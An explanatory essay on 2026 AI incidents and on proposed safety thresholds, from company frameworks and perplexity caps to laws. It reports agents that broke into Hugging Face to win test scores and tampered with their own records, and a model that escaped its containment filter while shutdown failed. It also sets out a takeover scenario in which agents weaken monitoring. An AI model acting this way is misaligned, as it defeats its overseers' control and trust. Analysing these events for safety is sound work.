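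How to classify the episode depends on the agents' motive. They were trying to get a passing score, and METR found no plan to take power or to escape from OpenAI for its own sake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of the activity had died down by the end of 13 July.

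People recognised what was happening much more slowly than events unfolded. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable", and they warned that the records were incomplete.

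In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she was very wrong about at the start. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and that they were after the answer keys. The team learned only on its second-to-last day at OpenAI that agents had been tampering with their own records. The investigators were experts studying a past event with the company's help, and people trying to judge a similar event as it happened would know much less.

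### An alarm that worked and a switch that didn't

OpenAI had a second failure on 20 September, this time during training. A research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

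OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It would not resume training the model that had got out, and planned to start a fresh run instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and says that frontier models are now trained without live internet access.

OpenAI has also built a new halt system for its research computers. Each job needs permission before a model can produce more output, and staff or monitoring software can withdraw that permission. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that this stops a model within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the halt system fails. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay to permissions that the computers store temporarily, and says that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier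 research jobs, with others to follow.

This is an example of a preparation that moves the point of no return. If the system had been working on 20 September, the model would have stopped less than 20 minutes after it triggered the monitors' search for trouble, instead of nearly three hours. But noticing and acknowledging the problem would have taken almost all of those 20 minutes, and a faster switch would not shorten those steps. The system also depends on the model running on OpenAI's computers, because a stolen or escaped copy on somebody else's machines could run without permission.

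### Recovery, or rehearsal?

On a reassuring reading, these events were nowhere near a point of no return, because people lost control only locally and got it back. The agents in July were pursuing a score in a test, and the model in September was seeking help with a question. Neither the agents nor the model had any leverage to stop OpenAI from turning them off. The failures also had ordinary causes, such as a badly isolated software store and an unreliable shutdown, and OpenAI has since fixed some of these causes.

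Cotra saw the July attack differently. Compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, when single agents edited the tests they were supposed to pass, the attack seemed to Cotra to be "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. The next step would be a rogue deployment, in which agents run secretly and persistently on the company's computers. Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be capable of this within about six months. They might then weaken the monitoring, recruit newer, more capable models, and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. Once governments and armies depended on the same systems, the agents could seize power openly.

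In that story the point of no return comes long before the seizure of power. It might be the day the agents gain control of the software meant to detect them, and the staff's dashboard would show nothing wrong. Cotra therefore wasn't sure that people would get another warning as clear as this one.

The 50 per cent figure is not very reliable. It is based on a comparison of two kinds of incident and the assumption that one more jump of the same size would be enough, but nobody has a scale for measuring such jumps. The missing steps may also be the hard ones. The agents would have to hide from people who were looking for them and survive repeated shutdowns, and the group in the July records made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer, which is plausible but has not been shown.

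The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what happened and the second is about what comes next. Knowing that people recovered control is little help in choosing between them. People can by definition still recover before a point of no return, so anyone would expect a run of recoveries whether the point was near or far.

The difficulty of each recovery would be more informative. If AI incidents took longer and longer to contain, or needed more and more outside help, that would be a warning, like the growing response of an atomic pile close to criticality. The July attack, which involved hundreds of agents, lasted for days, and the September escape, which involved a single research model, lasted for hours. These incidents are too different to show a trend.

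Anyone looking for such a trend would need a complete record of incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst in more depth. Even with a good log, a fall in incidents might mean that agents were behaving better or that they had become better at hiding, and no one could tell which from the count alone.

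### Lines that companies drew for themselves

If nobody can see the point of no return, people can still draw a line well short of it and agree in advance what to do when AI gets there. Such a line has to be something that people can measure, and it has to come with an action. It also needs a margin. Suppose that AI would be dangerous at some level of ability D, that ability doubles every d months, and that a response takes R months. The line then has to be no higher than

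D × 2^(−R/d).

If an AI's ability doubles every three months and a response takes six months, the response has to start by the time the AI reaches a quarter of the dangerous level to be finished in time. If the response takes a year, it has to start by a sixteenth of that level.

The leading companies have written lines of this kind into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company doesn't release a model that reaches High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A committee of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do, senior management can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

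For self-improvement, the 2025 version of the framework defined the Critical level as fully automated AI research. It gave two signs of this: an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, or a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. The second sign, which the framework called a lagging indicator, is easier to measure but leaves no safety margin. A company that waited four months to confirm it would by then have made about 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

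The other two companies set their thresholds at different points. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a lower threshold at AI that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, and a higher one at AI that dramatically sped up progress. Reaching the lower threshold required stronger protection against theft of the model and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned behaviour. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework distinguished AI that had substantially accelerated AI development from AI that could replace any team of its AI researchers at a similar cost, and also called for tighter security and a safety case. AI that can replace a junior researcher could arrive well before AI that can replace a team, so Anthropic's lower threshold left a larger safety margin. All three policies let the company decide for itself when it had reached a threshold.

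OpenAI has already applied its threshold for cybersecurity risk. In August 2026 the company said it had paused some AI development for two weeks, its first pause in response to safety concerns. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that one reason was an unreleased model, Astra, which OpenAI judged to present a Critical risk, and that the company's framework committed it to pausing at that level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

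In one respect this went well, because OpenAI acted when it only thought Astra might be over the line. But Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the company says Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that broke in were running on models on the permitted side of the line. Crossing the line also had a limited effect, since development resumed with stronger safeguards and OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September.

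A company that sets a limit can also change it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. There are good reasons to update such a document, but a company under commercial pressure, with a model close to the limit, is badly placed to judge whether the limit is out of date.

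Some of the most important decisions of 2026 didn't rest on a written threshold. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing its tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Such judgement can catch problems that nobody thought to write down in advance, but outsiders can't tell what the standard is or whether it has changed.

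### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *The Next Web* reported that the limits would change over time, and that a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed perplexity as a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested.

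Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be part of a word). If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing at random between eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is about 2.08 here. Both numbers fall as models get better, but they never reach their theoretical minimum because text is not completely predictable.

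Using this number as the line is attractive partly because researchers can calculate it before anyone uses the model. It also changes in small steps, so a limit can include a margin. And it is tied to an action, since companies would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it would make a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and are rewarded for success.

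oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which set loss beside an index of general capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss as each other, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.

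Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to the limit. They could shift their measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A cap on pretraining would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be a more dangerous way to improve a model. The incidents of 2026 give this some support, because during reinforcement learning and tests of agents, models learned or showed how far they would go for a reward. Companies also currently measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the numbers themselves.

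He proposed several measures instead, of a model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to define precisely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. However, the share of research that AI does is not the same as how much it speeds research up.

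The best outside attempt to measure that speed-up had mixed results. METR's evaluators had unusually good access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both they and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine it. If people with that much access can't agree on how fast self-improvement is going, any limit on its speed would be open to constant dispute.

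### Lines in law and diplomacy

A law could take the decision away from the companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a government department for AI.

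Of these proposals, this one specifies the most definite action. The precursor traits also give it a margin, because the ban would apply before superintelligence existed. But the traits are hard to choose, because one that appears early enough to be a useful warning is likely to appear in systems that people already use. The magazine *Reason* claimed in the headline of a November article that the ban would criminalise today's AI. How measurable the line is would depend on the test for each trait, and companies would have every reason to train models that fell just short of meeting it. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That would spare more existing products, but it would need the measurement that METR found so difficult.

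In a speech on 30 November, published as "We need to draw a line in the sand", the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that a tipping point might be near, at which AI improves itself without human direction. He proposed a broader limit, calling on all countries to agree that humans must always stay in control. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use.

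This tipping point is too vague to measure. At AI companies where software does much of the research, people still choose the goals and approve the spending, and somebody could argue that this counts as human direction as long as one person still gives approval. The speech set no margin and did not specify what governments would do if AI reached the line. A diplomatic principle may have to start out vague, since countries rarely agree on numbers before they agree that there is a problem. Disclosure and independent checks could later supply some of the measurements that a stricter agreement would need.

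OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a different closing window. It says that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give people who protect computer systems an advantage over those who attack them. It urges governments to act before the window closes, but doesn't say how anyone could tell that it had closed.

### Is a crude line better than none?

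One argument for a crude line is that everyone can see it at the same time. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause together with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be hard to reach. Each company might be willing to stop only if the others did. If three companies each had an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising a danger, all three would recognise it only about half the time. A public number that they had all accepted beforehand would remove that source of disagreement, even if it was a poor measure of danger. Speed limits work in much the same way. A driver and a police officer can agree on whether a car was going faster than 30 miles an hour, even though that is not the exact speed at which it becomes dangerous.

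But thousands of past accidents show roughly where a speed limit should be. There have been no large-scale losses of control over AI, so a line for AI might be far too low or far too high. Kaplan's first two objections also amount to saying that AI companies could do something drivers can't, the equivalent of redesigning a car so that 60 miles an hour reads as 30. And a line can make people careless before they reach it. Nobody at OpenAI had to regard the July tests as critical, because no model had yet received that rating.

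Several lines together are harder to cheat, since a company that trained its models to do well on one measure would probably show up on another. But they also produce more false alarms. If five measures each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 41 per cent. After a few needless pauses, companies and voters might stop taking the alarms seriously. It makes sense to respond to the first alarm with a small step, such as an outside inspection or a week's delay, and to keep long pauses for cases where several measures raise the alarm.

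Another approach is to shift the burden of proof to developers. Most of these proposals let AI development continue until a measurement shows that it is dangerous, which works badly if the danger is hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Uncertainty would then be a reason to wait. The halt system follows the same principle by cutting off a model's output when the system itself fails.

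OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. Somebody would also have to judge these arguments. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Rivals and governments would have to take such a judgement largely on trust, and would be least inclined to when they had a lot to lose by stopping.
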